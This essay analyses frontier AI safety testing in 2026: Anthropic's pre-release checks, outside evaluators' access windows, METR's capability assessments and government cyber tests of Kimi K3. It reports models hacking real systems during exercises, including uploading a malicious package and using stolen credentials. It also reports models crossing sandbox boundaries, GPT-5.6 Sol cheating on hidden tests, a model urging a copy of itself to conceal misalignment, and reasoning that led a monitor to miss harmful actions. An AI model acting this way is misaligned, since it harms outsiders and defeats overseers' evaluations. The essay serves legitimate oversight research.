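First, the check can miss rare behaviour that appears only in long sessions. Long working sessions are hard for the automated auditor to simulate convincingly. By the rule of three, testers also need about 30,000 independent runs without the behaviour to put its rate below 0.01%. Adding computers allows more runs at once but doesn't make a long run finish sooner. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed that summer, single runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so some would not have finished within 24 hours.

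The second reason is that the company kept the testing group small to limit the damage the model could do, but a small group does not produce the variety of tasks that a whole company does. Replaying a week's requests was a sensible way to add variety. However, staff had written those requests for weaker models, and they later gave Mythos Preview broader access and watched it less closely. The replay missed these new conditions, just as a survey drawn from an old census misses new settlements.

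Third, the deadline encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures, such as stealing the model's weights. Few people listing a dozen failures to test for would have thought to include carelessly shutting down a colleague's evaluation.

Anthropic plans to rehearse the tests on an even earlier version of the model, so that technical problems do not use up the 24-hour window, and to run more tests inside the real agentic tools. Both changes seem likely to help, though neither makes the window longer.

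### Whether Anthropic repeated the check

In April, Anthropic said that it would repeat the check for future models, but it is hard to tell from outside whether it has. The contents lists of the Mythos 5 card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, include no section like the one that described the February check. The company could still run the check routinely without giving it a heading. It is also unclear whether the company ran one for Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 or Opus 5.5.

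Most of the documented changes apply once a model is running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

This makes monitored use the second stage of the assessment, which provides much more evidence than the first. The two-stage approach suits a reversible decision, but the first stage still has to catch any harm the company could not undo.

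### Shorter testing for models that are no stronger

Anthropic also saves effort by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. If the new model does not extend what Anthropic's models can do, the company may skip resource-intensive work such as uplift trials, reasoning that it is unlikely to change the verdict. This is the kind of relative assessment the Frontier Model Forum described, used here to decide where scarce experts spend their time.

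Anthropic used this lighter process to assess Opus 5's chemical and biological risks. It ran only automated tests, with no expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to get the model to give dangerous help) and no trials with human participants. It judged that Opus 5 was weaker overall than Mythos 5 at the most dangerous kind of biological work.

The automated tests did not show this. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on them and sometimes slightly better, for example scoring 0.59 against 0.56 on questions about virology. Anthropic relied on other evidence, including a few experiments in which a model planned a 24-hour protein-design project by itself. In the one it describes in detail, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its single run, while Opus 5 failed to deliver in both of its runs. Anthropic attributes this to Opus 5's habits, such as spending hours on unnecessary checks of its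 work. That is plausible, but three runs are not much evidence, and a user might be able to correct such habits with better instructions.

The comparison is also circular, because Anthropic uses it to decide whether a model gets the deeper tests, but might need those tests to discover that the comparison is wrong. For Mythos 5, Anthropic got its strongest sign of danger in this category from an exercise with human participants, which it did not run for Opus 5. Biologists paired with AI experts had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease, and two of the three teams without a specialist in the field beat all three teams that had one.

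The judgement also seems to have affected the safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the public under the name Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that restrict advanced biology. Opus 5 got the same level of biological protection as the older Opus 4.8.

A finding about one model can depend on an earlier finding about another. Anthropic notes that it concluded Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could not dramatically speed up AI research based on the limit it had already set for a more capable earlier model. The most capable model at the time was Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about it with less confidence than for any previous model. Mythos 5 was more capable still, so Anthropic had to test the question directly.

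Comparing models by capability is of almost no use for predicting how they will behave. In a simulated test that Anthropic ran later, models faced tasks they could not finish without crossing the boundary of their sandbox. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, the much more capable Mythos 5 in 59%, and its successor Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic nevertheless describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try. Anthropic was right to assess Opus 5's alignment separately.

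OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 distinguishes scalable evaluations, which are automated and can be repeated often, from deep dives, which take more resources and can include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies. The company decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has become dangerous, and uses deep dives to check the results of the automated tests. As with AISI's tiers, a model that wrongly passes the automated tests may never get a deep dive.

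### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic sums up the danger of a catastrophe arising from its models' misaligned behaviour in a short verbal rating.

| Date in 2026 | Rating | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| February | Very low | Risk report |
| 7 April | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
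| 24 July | Very low | Opus 5 |
| 14 August | Low | Risk report |

The April rating comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). In it, Anthropic also admits to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and warns that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. The June card originally rated the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June.

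Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised the rating in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report covers the period up to 15 July. The new rating appeared three weeks after the one for Opus 5.

Anthropic analysed the four incidents in September. All of them happened in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. The testers told each model to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a practice target and said it had no internet access, but by mistake it did. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's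 database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The other two incidents involved an internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview, the model that went through the 24-hour check, was not involved in any of them.

On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that their actions were reckless. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still went ahead, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic says it should not have based such strong claims on the models' stated beliefs, and that it did so because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

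The first search for incidents was also incomplete. It covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, but it left out a set that should have been included. The company found the fourth incident in August, while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

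### What earlier tests could have shown

The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, a month before the 24-hour check. If Anthropic had read the transcript in time, the February team would have known, without running any new test, that a Claude model had already broken into outsiders' systems during a test. But the company generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and it says its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

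Anthropic's pre-release tests had also never included a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since built a simulated one and made it a standard part of its testing. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. At those rates, five runs would almost certainly have exposed the problem in Mythos 5, and ten would miss it in Opus 5 only about 2% of the time. A one-day check has time for that, but not for the tens of thousands of runs needed to catch the same behaviour in ordinary work.

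Anthropic designed this scenario knowing about the incidents, which makes the test look more obvious than it was in February. The percentages are not estimates of how often the models would do such things in normal use, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke them. In every harmful run, the model had also stated that the situation was fake in some way, which was correct because it was a simulation.

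Some of the failures were in how people and monitors handled warnings. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments that rewarded cheating contributed to the incidents. Automated monitors had flagged these environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, which left the environments in use for longer. When Anthropic ran its after-the-fact monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when given only the requests, actions and results. Engineers could have discovered this weakness before any incident by testing the monitor on transcripts of harmful actions accompanied by an innocent explanation.

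## Outside evaluators with days or weeks before release

Anthropic gave its own staff one day to test Mythos Preview, but they could run any test they liked. Outside evaluators usually get more time but less access to the model. Most work through an API, which lets them send requests to the model and read its answers but not look inside it. Companies often don't disclose how long this access lasts, and the figures they do publish measure different things.

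For example, METR got access to OpenAI's o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and stopped testing on 9 September, and OpenAI released the model on 12 September. METR therefore had six days to test it, although its access began nine days before the release.

### How long the windows were

The Substack writer miclchen collected published figures up to April 2026 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so readers who need certainty have to check the originals. Charnock and colleagues also give the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The entries from June 2026 onwards come from METR, Anthropic and a news report. The other rows rely on miclchen's quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. A dash marks a missing figure.

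| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time with access | Time spent testing | First access before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | – | – |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | – |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | – | Three weeks | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | Under a week | – | 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | – | Two weeks | 15 days |
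| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | – | 8 days | At least 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | – | – | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | – | 8 days | – |
| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | METR | – | – | – |
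| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | METR | 10 working days | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | AISI | Reportedly none | None | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November 2026 | METR | – | – | At least 47 days |

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

The table shows no clear trend. METR had a week with GPT-4.5 and two or three weeks with most later models for which there is a figure. AISI had less time with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, and none with Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic turned AISI down for the first time while giving access to similar American organisations. AISI had access again two months later, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz,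 2026) lists its tests among the contents of the Mythos 5.2 system card.

The table doesn't reliably show whether windows have grown, as METR's rows suggest, or shrunk, as AISI's suggest, because many models had outside testing of unknown length. If companies are less willing to publish a two-day window than a three-week one, the table overstates how much time they typically give outside evaluators.

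Evaluators also need to finish early enough for the company to act. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before its release and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before. That may be enough time to add a safeguard or postpone a launch, but hardly enough to retrain a model and test it again.

### The dispute over testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and that some testers had less than a week to check o3. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

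METR's three weeks with o3 do not contradict the report, which concerned only some testers. OpenAI's reply is partly right, because automation speeds up any test that somebody has already written. But it helps much less in finding dangers that nobody has thought of, and the GPT-4 tester was probably describing discoveries of that kind.

### Apollo Research and Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received one checkpoint (a version saved during training) of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time to test than those dates suggest.

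Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Apollo found no blatant misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's output often included statements that it was probably being tested. Apollo thought it would learn little about the model's real behaviour without substantial new experiments, which it expected to take a long time to develop.

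This was a sound decision because Apollo's clean results were weak evidence given such clear signs of evaluation awareness, and a formal report would have made them look stronger than they were. The Famine Review Committee made a similar decision when it left North Gaza unclassified.

The decision did not stop the release, however. A missing assessment protects the public only if the company has agreed in advance to treat it as a reason to wait or to limit access. Without that agreement, the company can release the model as planned even when an evaluator says it ran out of time.

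### A quick upper bound for Mythos 5

METR (2026) tried to get a quick upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities by starting with 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, some of them in research and development. If a model fails nearly all of the hardest tasks, evaluators can skip the easier ones and conclude that its ability lies below that level. If Mythos 5 had failed all 38, its success rate on such tasks would have been below about 8% by the rule of three.

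But Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, and it generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview. METR could not set an upper bound because it had no harder tasks ready to run. A longer window would have helped only if it gave METR enough time to write and check new ones.

METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and, in a more open-ended task, focus on the wrong measures of success. The results also fitted the trend in earlier models, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported this judgment.

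That judgement is reasonable but rests on little evidence. The mistakes might disappear with better instructions, and evaluators who assume that a model is on trend will be slow to notice one that is not. METR acknowledged that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the company.

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had much deeper access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding tool, and answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) still could not get a reliable measurement because it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

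METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol planted code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, but the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating. AISI uses an 80% success rate, so the two organisations' figures are not comparable.

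| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

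For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 3 out of 10, so its 50% horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 7 out of 10 and the horizon is above 16 hours. If the four cheating attempts are discarded, it succeeds on 3 out of 6 and the horizon is exactly 16 hours. METR had few informative long tasks to begin with, and discarding the cheating attempts left several of them with no data.

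No way of counting the runs in which a model cheated solves the problem, because whether it could have done the task honestly cannot be determined from the record of the run. To find out, METR would have had to repair the tasks, reword the instructions and run the model again. Its standard method gives the lowest of the three estimates, so any error probably makes the model look less capable than it is.

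METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected overt misbehaviour in its internal use of the model and told METR about it, so METR thought the company would probably notice worse tendencies too. This reasoning holds only if bad behaviour stays visible. If a later model misbehaves less, training may have improved its behaviour or may have taught it to hide misbehaviour. METR says evaluators cannot tell which from an ordinary test before release and would need deep access to the company's internal systems. In some of the incidents at OpenAI, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

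OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says they did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What longer windows allow and cost

More time would clearly have helped Apollo, but time was only part of the problem for METR. Charnock and colleagues similarly treat an evaluator's time, access to the model and information about the model separately. They combine access and information into three access levels.

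| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: requests and answers, sometimes with written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: a full view of the internals, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

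Evaluation times in their taxonomy range from none before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 working days, which a European code of practice considers appropriate for most tests. Evaluators with no early access have to use the public version, so by the time they find a danger, the public already has the model. The public version's guardrails can also hide the model's capabilities, and its usage limits may stop evaluators from collecting enough data for a statistically significant result.

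Evaluators with little time can run tests they have already prepared. With more time, they can also design tests for the particular model, fix faults and repeat the work. Some of the long hacking runs Anthropic examined lasted 34 hours. Three full days would be enough for two such runs in a row, giving testers one chance to correct a fault found after the first, and two weeks would be enough for nine.

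Charnock and colleagues describe three costs of giving evaluators more:

- **Delay.** A long evaluation can interfere with the release schedule.
- **Staff time.** Employees have to set up the access, answer questions and oversee the evaluators.
- **Security.** An evaluator could leak trade secrets or ways round the safeguards, misuse a version without guardrails, or carry know-how to a competitor. This risk depends more on the depth of access than on its length.

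They think companies can probably manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each evaluator needs, and one employee to coordinate the work. This is plausible for security, though they acknowledge that the precautions take staff time. These methods can't remove the delay, and a company that believes a rival is about to release a similar model will care about every week.

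A company can avoid the delay by giving evaluators access earlier, but then they test a less finished model. METR tested an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested two early versions of GPT-5.5. The Financial Times reported criticism of this practice in 2025, and OpenAI responded that the checkpoints were basically identical to the models it released. That may be true of a model's capabilities in its last weeks of training, but it is riskier to assume about its guardrails and behaviour, which developers often keep adjusting until the end. Evaluators could do the slow work on an early version and keep a day or two to repeat the most important tests on the final one.

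### Why METR came to rely on company information

METR began supplementing its tests with company information well before those tests reached their limit. When it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it also used the model's written reasoning and OpenAI's statements about the model's training and expected capabilities, as it had for GPT-5. In March 2026, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was at the limit of its method, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. By November, METR's researchers were reporting that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, as stated in the full title of their post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

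By then METR was relying mainly on company information. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee from a team that follows AI's effect on the company's research. METR combined this with what it knew about earlier models and supplemented it with its own tests on three tasks. It also used a source it could not disclose.

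The sources could be partly checked against one another. According to METR's findings, which Anthropic prints in the system card, Mythos 5.1 did very well in a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. But it was below expert level at open-ended research and at conceptual arguments, which require more judgement. The employee had noticed the same weakness in everyday work. METR also considered it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model on tasks resembling the speedrun, which would make that score a poor guide to the rest of its research ability.

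The questions had also changed. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. An evaluator can give a model five tasks, as METR did, and still know nothing about the second question, because the answer is in the company's records and the experience of its staff.

An obvious weakness is that the company under assessment supplies the evidence. Aid agencies have a similar problem when they ask a village leader how much help the village needs. METR does question what it receives. Anthropic's technical staff had estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, and METR suspected that this was too high. In May, METR (2026) judged that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion,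 partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions were too crude. METR could criticise the survey because it knew how Anthropic had carried it out, but it is much harder to spot a problem in data that a company has left out.

Companies can also make an outside assessment sound firmer than it was. In its summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. METR thought the model was probably unable to automate long research projects, but said it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

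### Mythos 5.2 in September and November

The next model, Mythos 5.2, shows how much an assessment can change with better access. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot and recorded its observations on 23 September, 47 days before the model's release on 9 November. On 5 November it published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| | Observations of 23 September | Assessment of 5 November |
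|---|---|---|
| Subject | An early version of Mythos 5.2 | AI's effect on research across Anthropic |
| Evidence | API access, a questionnaire and an interview | About 15 interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use |
| Main conclusion | Clearly better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to automate AI research fully | Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before |

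Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. They estimated that the recent pace was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

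The two conclusions are compatible, because a model can greatly speed up research without being able to take it over. But someone who read only the September observations would have learned little about the acceleration. Evaluators could check models one at a time and keep finding that none can replace a researcher, while the company's research keeps accelerating.

The difference matters for Anthropic's own danger threshold. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below that threshold partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. At the top of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4 times. METR's figures therefore neither show nor rule out that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely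 read commentary on AI, argued from the November estimate that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as over the threshold.

METR took a similar but more cautious view of earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

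### Reviewing the company instead of the model

METR has been moving towards periodic reviews of a whole company since at least late 2025, when METR (2025) set out plans to extend its risk assessments across the industry. It carried out one such exercise in February and March 2026 and another from August to October. Under the proposal in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, evaluators would examine three subjects:

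- **Alignment:** what the company's internal incidents reveal, and whether its training may be suppressing signs of something worse.
- **Control:** whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **Research speed:** how much automation is accelerating the growth of capabilities.

An evaluator with ten days of API access can say little about any of them, because they depend on training methods, monitoring systems and incident records, most of which serve several models at once. A test tied to the launch also comes too late for the risks of internal use. A periodic review doesn't have to wait for a launch, and it gives reviewers time to ask for missing data and challenge the answers they get.

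The drawback is that the findings become outdated. METR published its review of the automated-research risks from the mid-July models on 5 November, 113 days later, and Anthropic had released two more Mythos models by 9 November. A company with a fixed review date would still need a way to hold the review early when a new model is much stronger than expected.

Reviews with the same name can also differ greatly in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but asked for no redactions. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get much wider access, similar to an employee's, and publish its results. Anthropic reasoned that some safety information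 would help attackers or competitors, so outsiders should examine it and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

METR was able to publish its overall conclusions about risk in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

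Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An auditor needs a clear claim to check, but AI companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and there is no agreed way to measure that risk. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at those tests. On this view, employee-level access lets an evaluator see much more of the evidence, but people who see the same evidence may still disagree about how dangerous the model is.

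## Government testing after release: Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, put its model Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and announced that it would release the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, published their assessment of K3 a week later, on 23 July. Moonshot then met its deadline for the weights, according to *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026).

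The four days between the assessment and the release of K3's weights were the last in which anyone could withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which came out a few days earlier, lists what a developer permanently loses by publishing weights: the ability to monitor users, ban those who misuse the model, repair its safeguards or take it back. Other people can train away the model's refusals and run copies where nobody can monitor them. K3's size limits who can do this, at least for now. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, too much for a home computer but not for a rented server.

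Neither government had an obvious way to make a Beijing company delay a release, so the assessment was most useful as a warning to people who defend networks.

### Two tests in a week

The agencies ran only some of their hacking tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They don't elaborate, but this was probably mostly because they didn't have the model's weights. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested that model, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. It could not do that with K3 before 27 July. Relying on someone else's servers may have limited how many runs the testers could make or which private tests they were willing to send.

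One of the two tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The model earns partial credit through 16 flags, ranging from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution).

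The other was The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour, 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Each run stopped at 100 million tokens.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Completed attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

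The 76% comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3's 32% is a share of flags, not of targets. The model got part of the way on many targets but finished none.

K3's lead of about 8 points over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is probably real, but its size is uncertain because GLM-5.2's score differed by 3 points between two assessments. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in its earlier report on the model, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and the joint assessment gave it 24.4%. Random error would not usually produce a gap that large, so the testers probably changed something in the set-up.

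### An overall estimate from one benchmark

CAISI also places models on a single scale of hacking ability. It uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for comparing students who have taken different exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time. CAISI scales the results so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise that model's chance from 50% to 91%.

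The method can compare models given different tests if enough tasks link them. CAISI had several sets of hacking tasks for most models but only the 41 tasks in ExploitBench for K3, so K3's estimate had a wider confidence interval than the others.

The larger weakness is that all 41 tasks concern one piece of software, V8. More tasks of the same kind would have narrowed the confidence interval but not fixed this. A model that happened to know V8 badly would do poorly on the whole set, much as 41 households on one street would all report the same power cut. The interval describes only how precisely the agencies measured K3's ability to attack V8, but they used the result as an estimate of its general hacking ability.

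### What 0 of 41 and 1 of 10 can show

Confidence intervals for the main counts are easy to compute from the binomial distribution. For 0 successes in 41, the upper limit comes from the same equation as the rule of three, but with 2.5% in place of 5%, because a two-sided interval splits the risk of error between its ends:

(1 − p)^41 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/41) = 8.6%

For 1 success in 10, the upper limit is the rate at which one success or none would have a 2.5% chance:

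(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 = 0.025, so p = 44.5%

| Result | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| K3: 0 full exploits in 41 tasks | 0% | 0% to 8.6% |
| K3: 1 completed attack in 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| Best US model: 7 completed attacks in 10 | 70% | 34.8% to 93.3% |

The first interval would apply to browser vulnerabilities in general only if the 41 were a random sample, which they were not. The result is safer to read as a comparison between models. K3 completed none of the tasks and the leading models completed about half of the same ones, so an unlucky choice of tasks can't explain the difference. Something that affected all of K3's runs, such as a limit on the number of messages, could still explain it.

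The ten runs on The Last Ones fit the formula better, since they are repeated attempts at the same task. But they all test K3 on a single network, so even a thousand runs would not show how it would do against a different company.

The second and third intervals overlap between about 35% and 44%, but comparing the two counts directly is a better test of whether K3 could be as good as the best US model. If both models had the same success rate, chance would produce a difference as large as 1 against 7 only about 2% of the time, and one as large as 1 against 6 about 6% of the time. Ten runs can detect a gap of that size but not much less. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range six times, compared with three for an earlier version. That may well be progress, but chance alone would produce a difference that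 large more than a third of the time.

K3's single success matters more than its low average because it shows that the model can carry out the whole attack. The agencies concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it to and gives it a way into the network. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 52% after seven attempts and 90% after 22. Failed attempts on a real network might alert someone, but the test doesn't measure that risk because The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

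### Whether the testers drew out K3's full ability

K3 may have been better at hacking than these results suggest. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it took nearly an hour per task in a test of office work and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. If it was slow and expensive because it used many tokens, it would complete fewer steps on a fixed token budget than a model that used fewer. Its average of 17 steps could mean that it got stuck around that point, or that it ran out of tokens while still making progress.

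AISI admitted to a bias in this direction in its July study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. It wrote that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because it had not tailored its methods to them. AISI judged the shortfall to be slight but did not measure it, which would have required tailoring the methods.

AISI repeated its comparison on short hacking tasks with 20 times the token budget and a larger set of tasks, and the open models still matched the same closed ones, so the tight budget had not distorted that comparison much. But when CAISI ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt from the model's developer, it found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The prompt can evidently affect scores, and the agencies had a week to find the right one for K3.

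Refusals do not explain the difference between K3's results and those of the US models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The agencies tested the US models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, so refusals should not have affected their results much either.

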